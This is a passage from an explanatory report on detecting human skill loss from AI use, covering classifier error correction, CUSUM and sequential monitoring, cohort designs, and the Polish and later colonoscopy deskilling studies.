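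This search would not have found skill erosion, and Sharma and colleagues did not intend it to. By their definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Their example of a harmless loss is forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. The first filter also discards purely technical use, so the conversations of a programmer who handed every bug to Claude would probably never have reached the second model. The models also assessed each conversation separately, so they could not detect a person's shift from asking for hints to asking for complete fixes.

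A search for skill erosion would need to follow the same accounts for months and look for changes such as a shift towards asking for complete fixes. That shift might be an early signal, because staff in the hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues changed how they worked before they began to describe a loss of ability. However, it would show only that people were getting less practice. Classifiers could also look for remarks such as "I used to be able to do this myself", but people make these only if they notice the loss. None of the studies described so far has tested whether either pattern predicts a lower score on a test without AI.

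### Correcting a flagged rate for classifier error

Whatever a classifier looks for, the share of conversations it flags is not the share that really have the problem. Two properties of the classifier connect them. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. (These correspond to the hit rate and to one minus the false-alarm rate in the test of code reviewers described earlier.) If *p* is the true rate, then

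flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. The true rate is (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005/0.795, or about 0.63%. A million conversations would include about 6,290 true cases, of which the classifier flags about 5,030 and misses 1,260. It also flags about 4,970 harmless conversations. About half the flags are false because harmless conversations so outnumber true cases that wrongly flagging 0.5% of them produces almost as many false flags as correct ones.

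For rare harms, the estimated rate depends mostly on the classifier's specificity. With the same 1% of conversations flagged, a specificity of 99.9% would imply a true rate of 1.13%, while a specificity of 99% would imply that every flag was false. Telling these cases apart requires checking many conversations by hand. If reviewers read 1,000 harmless conversations and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged five, the real false-alarm rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

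In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their classifier on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. They then ran it on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations and, under a broad definition, it labeled 4.90% of them as being about mental health. But at 95% specificity, false alarms alone should account for about 5%, so correcting for the classifier's error rates gives a true rate slightly below zero. Either the specificity must have been higher on the full dataset, or the human reviewers' yes-or-no judgments must not have matched the broad definition. Under a strict definition, which required a real person asking for help with a psychological problem, the share was only 0.21%. A team screening for skill loss would also have to choose between broad and strict definitions,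 and that choice could affect its estimate more than any correction for classifier error.

Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on seven scales. The larger model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the first filter had dropped about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe. The study reports no specificity, so readers can't correct its rates for false positives. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, those errors alone would produce the study's 0.076% rate of severe cases. False positives are unlikely to explain the whole rate, since the summaries describe the same detailed patterns across many conversations, such as users who sent a message the AI had written and immediately regretted it. But the true rate could be well below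 the published one, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

Checking the flags takes less work than measuring specificity. In the invented example, people could read a random 400 of the 10,000 flagged conversations, provided users had given permission. They would confirm about half, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That implies roughly 4,500 to 5,500 true cases among the flags per million conversations. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the cases that the classifier missed.

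Repeating the check also helps to distinguish a real trend from a change in the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the flagged rate rises from 1% to 1.2% over a year. If the classifier is as accurate as before, the true rate has risen from 0.63% to 0.88%, an increase of 40%. But people may instead have begun to write in ways that cause more false flags, and a fall in specificity from 99.5% to 99.3% would produce the same rise in the flagged rate with no change in the true rate. Reviewers reading a new sample of flags would confirm about 59% of them if the harm had become more common, but about 42% if the classifier had become less accurate.

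## Detecting a gradual decline in repeated measurements

Screening can suggest which skill to check, but repeated tests without AI are needed to show whether people are losing it. Suppose a monitoring team gives an AI-free debugging test to a new random sample of 2,500 programmers every month. Chance differences between samples give each month's average a standard error, or typical error, of 1/√2,500 = 0.02 standard deviations (SD). If programmers' skill falls by 0.005 SD a month, or 0.06 SD a year, one month's loss is only a quarter of the standard error, so the team would learn almost nothing from comparing each month with the last.

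Statisticians have good methods for finding small changes in noisy data, most of them developed for factories and medical safety. No published study appears to have used them to track the unaided skills of people who use AI.

### A fixed line and a running total

The simplest alarm triggers when a monthly average falls to a fixed line three standard errors, or 0.06 SD, below the baseline. Ignoring noise, the average reaches this line in month 12. The rule applies to each month separately, so eleven low scores in a row do not trigger the alarm if none of them reaches the line.

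The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from month to month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the shortfall from the baseline in month t, measured in standard errors, and S starts at zero. A shortfall adds to S only if it exceeds the allowance k. Because S can't go below zero, years of good scores don't build up credit that would hide a later decline. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and again ignoring noise, the example runs as follows:

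| Month | True loss (SD) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 2.00 | 5.25 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises an alarm in month 8, four months before the average reaches the fixed line. Noise narrows this lead because chance variation can push a sample across the line early. With noise included, about two-thirds of CUSUM charts would have raised an alarm by month 8, compared with about 36% of fixed lines. By month 9, half of the fixed lines would have done so.

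CUSUM's advantage over the three-standard-error rule is larger when a small loss appears and then stays the same. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the two methods on charts designed to detect both rises and falls. If nothing has changed, the three-standard-error rule gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average, and CUSUM with the same settings as above gives one every 465. If the average shifts by half a standard error, the three-standard-error rule takes an average of 155 readings to detect the change and CUSUM takes 38. The three-standard-error rule is slightly faster for a shift of three standard errors, so people often run both, according to the chapter.

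A lower h can detect a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies CUSUM to an AI model's input data, describes a threshold of four standard deviations as common. Lowering h from 5 to 4 would cause a false alarm about every 168 readings instead of every 465. In the example without noise, the alarm would come no earlier, because S is still only 3.75 in month 7.

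CUSUM is designed to detect sudden shifts. Its parameter k is usually set to half the shift one wants to find, and *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) cites a proof that the method is optimal for a sudden shift of exactly twice k. CUSUM still detects a slow decline, but the standard estimate of the loss after an alarm is then too low because it averages over months in which skill kept falling. The estimate is k plus S divided by the number of months since S was last zero. In month 8 it is 0.5 + 5.25/6 = 1.375 standard errors, or 0.0275 SD, although the real loss has reached 0.04 SD.

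A team that suspects a steady decline should therefore also fit a straight line to the scores. If the baseline is known precisely, eight months of data would give an estimated decline of 0.005 SD a month with a margin of error of 0.0027, or roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD a year. Statisticians have also designed charts specifically to detect steady trends, and these can outperform CUSUM on slow drifts.

All of these methods need an accurate baseline. If the team measured it only once, with 2,500 people, and that sample scored one standard error too high, every later month would appear to fall short by one standard error. S would then rise by about 0.5 a month and trigger a false alarm in month 11, even if no skill had been lost. A baseline sample of 25,000 would cut the baseline's typical error to about a third of a monthly standard error, which is below the allowance k.

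### Baselines that move with the decline

Many monitoring systems compare new data with recent data instead of a fixed baseline. This makes sense for outbreaks, which are sudden. The Early Aberration Reporting System, for example, looks for unusual numbers of people with particular symptoms. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes its simplest version, which compares each count with the average of the previous seven and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds three standard deviations.

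Comparing each score with a recent average can miss a slow decline because the average declines too. Suppose skill falls by 0.005 SD a month and the team compares each month's score with the average of the previous six months. Those scores are on average 3.5 months old, so the gap is 3.5 × 0.005 = 0.0175 SD. The gap stays the same size even after 20 years of decline.

Both the new score and the six-month average contain chance error, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.0216 SD and the alarm line is at 0.065 SD. The gap would cross that line by chance in about 1.4% of months, or once in 70 months. By then, programmers would have lost 0.35 SD. Running CUSUM on the gaps would help in this example. Each gap is 0.81 standard errors, slightly more than the allowance, so S would pass 5 after about 17 months. But if the decline were slower than about 0.003 SD a month, the gaps would exceed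 the allowance only by chance.

Some systems leave a space between the baseline and the period they are testing. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, a study of a virus in pigs, tried a four-week "guard band" to keep the early phase of an outbreak out of the baseline. In the programming example, leaving the latest four months out of the baseline would widen the gap from 0.0175 to 0.0375 SD, but the gap would still not grow over time.

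*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for detecting changes in data streams, also describes a growing window, which keeps its starting point and adds each new reading. If the team used the average of all earlier months as its baseline, the gap would grow only half as fast as the real loss, and the score would reach the three-standard-error line in about month 25 instead of month 12. More generally, according to the survey, a badly chosen split between old and new data can make a change undetectable.

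A fixed baseline keeps a gradual decline visible, but scores may also change with the season or because the workforce takes on more beginners. The team can allow for this by comparing each month with the same month of the baseline year and by weighting the sample to keep the mix of experience constant. It shouldn't reset the baseline every year, because that would hide the losses so far. A moving baseline is useful alongside the fixed one for catching sudden changes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on online shopping data, uses both types on different datasets.

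### When the test changes

A chart of average scores can't show whether skill is falling or the test is getting harder. Suppose programmers' skill is constant but the test gets harder by 0.005 SD a month. Scores fall by 0.005 SD a month, every z is the same as before, and CUSUM again signals in month 8. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the cause, and it would make the team more confident that skill is falling.

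A change in the test's difficulty can just as easily hide a real decline. If questions leak and the test becomes 0.005 SD easier each month, a real decline of the same size would not show on the chart. Anchor questions can reveal whether the test has become easier or harder, but they have their own measurement error, which the team has to include in the standard error of the corrected scores.

Vaccine researchers had a similar problem when they set up rapid monitoring in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a trial run with the older whole-cell whooping cough vaccine. Researchers expected it to show a higher risk of seizures than the newer acellular vaccine, but the data seemed to show a lower risk. In the raw figures, they found strong long-term trends in recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection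 had improved. They noticed the error because they already knew roughly what the answer should be, which a team monitoring AI's effect on skill will not know.

As a precaution, researchers can test the same sample on a skill that AI use is unlikely to affect, such as reaction time. If those scores fall too, the cause may be lower effort or a change in who takes part. This test can't show whether the debugging questions have become harder, so anchor questions are still needed.

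### False alarms from repeated looks

Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If a team runs such a test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

This calculation assumes that the twelve looks are independent, which is nearly true when each month's sample is new and the baseline is very precise. If the team tests all the data collected so far at each look, each test shares most of its data with the previous one. The chance of a false alarm then grows more slowly, to roughly 20% after twelve looks, which is still four times what the team intended.

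The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the looks. With twelve looks, each gets 0.42%, and a test for declines requires a shortfall of 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.64. Without noise, this rule would raise an alarm in month 11 of the example. It keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5% for the year. However, the team has to decide in advance how many looks to take, and monitoring of a deployed product may have no planned end.

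Control charts such as CUSUM limit how often false alarms occur on average, though one will eventually happen. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, explain why this can be preferable to limiting the chance of even one false alarm, however long the method runs. A method with that stricter limit needs such strong evidence before raising an alarm that it may take a long time to detect a real change.

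False alarms become more frequent as a team adds charts. A CUSUM chart set to detect only declines, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, gives a false alarm about once every 930 months. A team that tracked ten skills in five groups of users would have 50 of these charts, each with that false-alarm rate, and could expect a false alarm from one of them about every 19 months. That is probably tolerable if an alarm leads to a closer look, but not if it leads directly to a public warning.

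### Sequential tests from vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers want to check new data every week or month rather than wait for a study to end. The Vaccine Safety Datalink therefore adopted sequential tests, whose thresholds are set to allow for repeated checks. It has used this approach, known as rapid cycle analysis, since 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*.

A common choice is the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. At each look, it compares how well two explanations fit all the data so far. One is that the vaccine adds no risk, and the other is that it adds whatever amount of risk fits the data best, so researchers don't have to guess the size of the harm beforehand. For counts of a side effect, the test statistic is

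LLR = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

where O is the number of cases observed and E the number expected without added risk. If O is no larger than E, the statistic is zero. With 20 cases observed and 10 expected, it is 3.86, meaning that the data are about 48 times as likely if the vaccine doubles the risk as if it adds none.

Before monitoring starts, researchers decide how many times they will check the data, then calculate a critical value for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). They can calculate it by simulating a million histories in which the vaccine is harmless, recording the highest LLR in each, and finding the value that only 5% of those highest LLRs exceed. They declare a signal as soon as the LLR from the real data passes the critical value.

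The test performed well in a trial on health insurance records covering about eight million people over six years. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that the trial looked for known harms of five drugs, including rofecoxib. The test found four of the five and gave no signal for two drugs chosen because they should be harmless.

For monthly test scores, the same reasoning gives a statistic equal to the square of the sum of all z values since monitoring began, divided by twice the number of months. A negative sum, which means that scores have risen, counts as zero. With twelve planned checks and a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, the critical value is about 2.65. In the programming example without noise, the statistic is 2.3 in month 6 and 3.5 in month 7, so this test raises an alarm in month 7, a month before CUSUM. However, the comparison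 favors this test, because CUSUM with these settings has only about a 1% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

MaxSPRT assumes that any harm has been present at a constant level from the start, which is reasonable for a vaccine but unlikely for skill erosion. Suppose programmers' skill is steady for two years and then begins to fall by 0.005 SD a month. The 24 steady months remain in the total and dilute the decline. With 36 planned looks, MaxSPRT would raise an alarm about eleven months after the decline began. CUSUM would still take eight months, because S can return to zero while scores are good.

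The test also depends on old data staying the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that standard sequential methods assume that data will not change once researchers have tested it. If a team regrades past assessments with a new marking system or adds late results, the original critical value may no longer give the intended error rate.

Correcting for repeated looks does not remove bias. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues measured both problems in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023), using American health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 *negative controls*, outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe, so any signal was a false alarm. They looked at the data in nine successive months, and the target false-alarm rate was 5%.

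| Correction | False alarms, comparison with the previous year | False alarms, comparison within the same people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Bias only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

To correct for bias, Schuemie and colleagues estimated how far the results for the negative controls typically strayed from zero effect, and required stronger evidence for a signal accordingly. This correction mattered more than correcting for repeated looks in the comparison with the previous year, but the comparison within the same people had little bias to correct. A team that compares programmers' scores with their scores from before they had AI is using something close to the weaker design, the comparison with the previous year, so it should worry at least as much about changes in the test and the sample as about the number of looks.

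### Confidence sequences

An alarm indicates only that something has probably changed. A *confidence sequence* also gives a range for the size of the change. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value 95% of the time if researchers choose the sample size in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it in every interval in the series. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies this as the key difference between the two. A team can therefore check the results as often as it likes, and stop or continue at any point, without making the range invalid.

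Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, show what happens without this protection. They repeated a simulated experiment hundreds of times and checked the results continuously. With ordinary 90% intervals, the chance of having been wrong at some point began at 10% and quickly grew. With the confidence sequence it never passed 10%. Their formula for the margin on either side of the average is

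margin = σ × √{ [2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²)] × ln[√(tρ² + 1)/α] }

where t is the number of readings, σ is their standard deviation, α is the permitted chance of error, and ρ is a number the researcher picks in advance to make the interval narrowest at a particular time. The price is a wider interval. With α at 5% and ρ chosen to suit month 12, the margin for the programmers' average loss in that month is 0.0175 SD, compared with 0.011 SD for an ordinary interval.

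In the example without noise, the confidence sequence first rules out zero loss in month 8. But it estimates the average loss since monitoring began, which lags behind the current loss during a steady decline. In month 12, the average loss over the year is 0.0325 SD, so the interval runs from 0.015 to 0.05 SD. The current loss is 0.06 SD, which is above that range. The interval is correct for the year's average, but anyone who read it as an estimate of programmers' current loss of skill would underestimate the damage.

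Shekhar and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect change. At each check, they build one sequence forward from the first reading and another backward from the latest. If the two sequences' intervals don't overlap, the early and recent data are inconsistent and the method declares a change. With α set to 0.1%, false alarms come at least 500 readings apart on average.

Shekhar and Ramdas's guarantee about how quickly their method detects a change assumes a jump from one stable level to another. In a gradual decline, the backward sequence mixes the latest scores with slightly older and better ones, so the two sequences separate more slowly than they would after a jump to the same level. The method also needs enough readings from before the change. They note that if the change comes after a single observation, no method can realistically detect it. A team that starts testing after most programmers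 have already begun to lose skill may be able to measure further decline, but it can't recover their original skill level.

### A proposal for clinical AI

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals usually check AI systems by hand and at irregular intervals, and may notice a problem only after it has harmed patients. They want developers to treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests with known error rates. Some tests would check whether the patients or the data have changed, and others whether the model has got worse.

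To test whether a model has got worse, a hospital would compare its score before deployment, M₀, with its score afterwards, M₁. The starting assumption is that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. If the data contradict this assumption strongly enough, the hospital concludes that the drop is too large. The tolerance is useful because with enough data even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant. Dolin and colleagues also propose tests to find groups of patients for whom the model has got worse.

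The proposal tracks the model's performance, not the user's. A diagnostic model passes if it remains as accurate as it was on its first day, even if the doctors who rely on it have become much worse at diagnosis without it. Dolin and colleagues cover only predictive models, such as risk scores, and exclude language models. They recommend that hospitals also track treatment patterns, delays and patient outcomes, but they don't include doctors' own skills.

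The test would work for users if M₀ and M₁ were their average scores without AI. With samples of 2,500 at both times and the tolerance τ set at 0.1 SD, the observed loss would have to exceed about 0.147 SD before the test rejected the starting assumption at the 5% level. If scores fell by 0.005 SD a month, the test would not reject until month 30, almost a year after the loss passed the tolerable limit. With τ at zero, it would reject in month 10. A team that wants to act before a loss reaches 0.1 SD should therefore set τ well below that.

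Dolin and colleagues assume that conditions are stable within each of the two periods they compare, which would not be true if skill were falling throughout. They say that detecting gradual decline from limited data is an open problem, especially within small groups of patients, and suggest that methods that track cumulative change are a promising direction. Data on users' skills would be even scarcer, because a hospital can often check a model's prediction by waiting for the diagnosis but can learn what a doctor can do unaided only by having the doctor work without AI.

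## Following groups of users over time

To link a decline in skill to AI, a monitoring team has to follow the same people over time, know when each of them started using AI, and compare them with similar people who did not. Otherwise, the team could blame AI for a decline that has another cause. For example, programmers' monthly debugging scores might fall because their employers have cut training. The comparison is easiest when some people start using AI on a known date and others don't start at all.

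### A cohort with a known start date

Suppose a company will give an AI coding assistant to 20 of its 40 offices on 1 March. In January, before anyone has used the assistant, a monitoring team enrols programmers in all 40 offices and gives them a supervised debugging test without AI. A year later the team retests the same people, including any who have stopped using the assistant.

The 20 offices without the assistant are the comparison group. They are a better choice than programmers who have the assistant but don't use it, because those programmers may be unusually skilled, as the non-users in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment probably were. Choosing the offices by lottery would be better still, because the two groups would then differ only by chance.

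Average scores rise from 62 to 63 points in the offices with the assistant and from 60 to 64 in the others. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the second change from the first:

(63 − 62) − (64 − 60) = −3 points

Programmers in the AI offices gained 1 point over the year, while the comparison group gained 4, perhaps because people do better on a test the second time. The AI group should have gained as much, so its programmers ended the year 3 points below where they would otherwise have been. Looking only at the AI offices would suggest a slight improvement. Comparing only the final scores would suggest a loss of 1 point, because the AI offices started 2 points ahead.

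This calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels. But if programmers in the AI offices had already been losing 3 points a year relative to the others, perhaps because they were moving into management and debugging less, that earlier trend would account for the whole estimate.

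Nobody can confirm the assumption, since nobody can observe what the AI group would have done without AI. Several rounds of tests before the start date can make it more or less believable. Rismanchian and colleagues checked earlier trends in how long students spent learning mathematics, again comparing word problems with graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. Before ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems was rising relative to graph problems by about 0.7% a quarter. After the release, it began to fall and kept falling. The earlier rise was statistically significant, so the two trends were not exactly parallel, but it ran in the opposite direction, so it can't explain the later fall.

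### Who adopts, who quits and who drops out

When access to AI isn't assigned at random, the people who start using it may differ from those who don't. *AI may hinder students performance* (Research in Estonia, 2025) describes a survey of 231 programming students at the University of Tartu in which frequent AI users tended to have weaker results. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether AI use lowered the students' results or struggling students turned to AI for help.

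A baseline test helps, but the right way to use it depends on why the adopters scored lower. Suppose AI has no effect on skill, the adopters start 0.5 SD below the non-adopters, and scores on the first and second tests have a correlation of 0.7. If the gap reflects a lasting difference in ability, it will still be 0.5 SD a year later, and difference-in-differences will correctly find no effect. But people may have adopted AI because of a low score that was partly bad luck. The gap would then shrink to about 0.35 SD, and the adopters would seem to have gained 0.15 SD. If AI had actually caused a loss of that size, the apparent gain would cancel it out and the analysis would miss it.

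The usual alternative is to compare people who had the same baseline score. This handles the bad luck correctly but makes the opposite mistake if the gap is lasting. It expects the gap to shrink to 0.35 SD, finds 0.5, and reports a loss of 0.15 SD that never happened. Two baseline tests a few months apart can help a team choose between the methods, because a gap due to bad luck should already have shrunk by the second. (People who keep adjusting their AI use to their recent results need the methods for continuous exposure.)

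Enrolling people who already use AI causes a different error. Suppose 1,000 programmers start using an assistant, and within six months 200 of them lose 0.5 SD of skill, notice that they are struggling, and quit using it. The other 800 lose nothing. A team that enrols current users at that point will find no decline, although the average loss among everyone who started was 0.1 SD. If some users had lost skill and kept using the assistant, their baseline would also be too low, because it would be measured after the loss. A cohort study should therefore enrol people before they first use AI and keep testing those who quit.

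Dropout from the study can also hide a loss. If test scores fall by an average of 0.05 SD among the 70% of AI users who stay in the study and 0.2 SD among the 30% who leave, the true average loss is 0.095 SD, but the team would measure only 0.05 SD. The team could pay people more to return for the last test, and compare the baseline scores and AI use of those who left with those who stayed.

Finally, the work may change when people start using AI. If the assistant fixes the easy bugs, programmers will spend their unaided time on hard ones and solve a smaller share of the bugs they attempt, even if their skill is intact. A fixed test avoids this problem, but many studies use records of ordinary work because those records already exist.

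### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known field evidence of skill erosion comes from such records. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in November and December 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

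The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to let doctors get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop appeared at all four centres. The study has strengths as a test of erosion because it measured unaided performance on real patients, and the doctors clearly had a skill to lose.

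The study had no comparison group. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so nobody knows how detection would have changed at a similar centre without AI. If detection had fallen by 4 points at such a centre, difference-in-differences would put the effect of AI at 2 points instead of 6. The trial's random assignment doesn't solve this, because it determined which of the later examinations used AI, and the main result compares earlier examinations with later ones.

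Critics have focused on other differences between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, so these two differences can't explain the drop. The reason for the examination could matter more, but the records omitted it for over a third of patients.

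Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

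The size of the workload increase is also uncertain. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the first period. Such similar numbers would be surprising if each centre had counted every eligible examination over three months, and the article does not explain them. If the centres instead selected about 200 each, the workload may not have risen so much, and how they chose the examinations would matter. Zhou separately found it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned.

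The study also lacks data on *withdrawal time*, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A doctor who hurries will miss more adenomas, so shorter withdrawal times could explain the fall in detection even if doctors had not become worse at recognizing an adenoma on the screen. They might have hurried because of a heavier workload, or because working with AI had made them less patient.

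The other outcomes are less informative than both sides have suggested. Margondai and colleagues say genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in adenomas per examination or in advanced adenomas. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. The fall was not statistically significant because the count varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the margin of error includes a fall of almost half. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.9 in both periods. Less attentive doctors would probably have found fewer in these patients too, so this result slightly favours a change in the patients as the explanation.

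Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of those before its introduction, though this difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the same system had raised detection by about 20%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have become worse at working without it. The pattern could also arise if the patients examined after AI's introduction had fewer adenomas, since this would lower detection both with and without AI.

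A few doctors account for most of the drop. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall drop would have been about 2 points. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

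Individual doctors' rates are noisy. In an article on The Hospitalist's website, the gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta said that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in a dataset this small. Pooling 19 doctors removes much of this noise, but the published confidence interval was calculated as if every examination were independent. If doctors differ in how they respond to AI, the real uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates.

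Other doctors accepted the result but disputed its meaning. In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who trust AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They called this skill reallocation and considered it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when AI fails. Budzyń and two colleagues replied to the letters, calling their own work hypothesis-generating and asking for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

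### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two later studies found no decline, though neither repeated the Polish design.

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | Before AI, then on AI-free days | 28.4% → 22.4% |
| Japan | 53, no novices | In AI-free rooms over three years | No decline |
| Norway | 6 experienced | Before AI, then after its removal | 28.3% → 27.2% |
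| Norway | 7 less experienced | Before AI, then after its removal | 31.9% → 36.3% |

(The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm, which are not all adenomas.)

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it and used cumulative sums to track each group's detection rate. Doctors who started with high rates got better at working without AI, and the others neither improved nor declined.

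An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also incorrectly described the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included only experienced ones. Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, so a small harm from AI could have slowed their progress without causing a decline. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without AI, which would have made unaided detection look better than it was.

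The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI was removed than before it was introduced, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. A 24% reduction in the odds would lower the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss of 5 percentage points. The odds in the Polish study fell by 31%, but the difference between the two results could be due to chance (p is about 0.07).

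The difference between the results may also be real. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

The less experienced group shows how dropout can mislead. Its detection rate seems to have risen by more than 4 percentage points, but three of its seven doctors, whose rates were low from the start, performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, down from about 70 to 110 in each earlier phase. Their smaller share of the examinations would raise the group's rate even if no doctor improved. The other four doctors' rate rose only from 37.5% to 38.8%, and the researchers' adjusted analysis also found no clear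 change.

The trial may have been too small to detect the change it was designed to find, from 30% to 35%. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group, but the standard formula gives about 1,370, more than either group performed in any phase.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined skill learning rather than erosion. Among six Polish doctors, those who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, ordinary differences in ability could explain the result.

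Reviewers have not reached a firm conclusion either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, classifies the Polish finding as a signal open to confounding, but does not discuss the Japanese or Norwegian studies. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that does consider the Norwegian trial, calls the evidence inconsistent. A loss of a few percentage points while doctors use AI remains plausible, but there is no good evidence that it lasts. A stronger study would introduce AI at different centres on randomly chosen dates, record withdrawal times, and test doctors both during AI use and after it stops.

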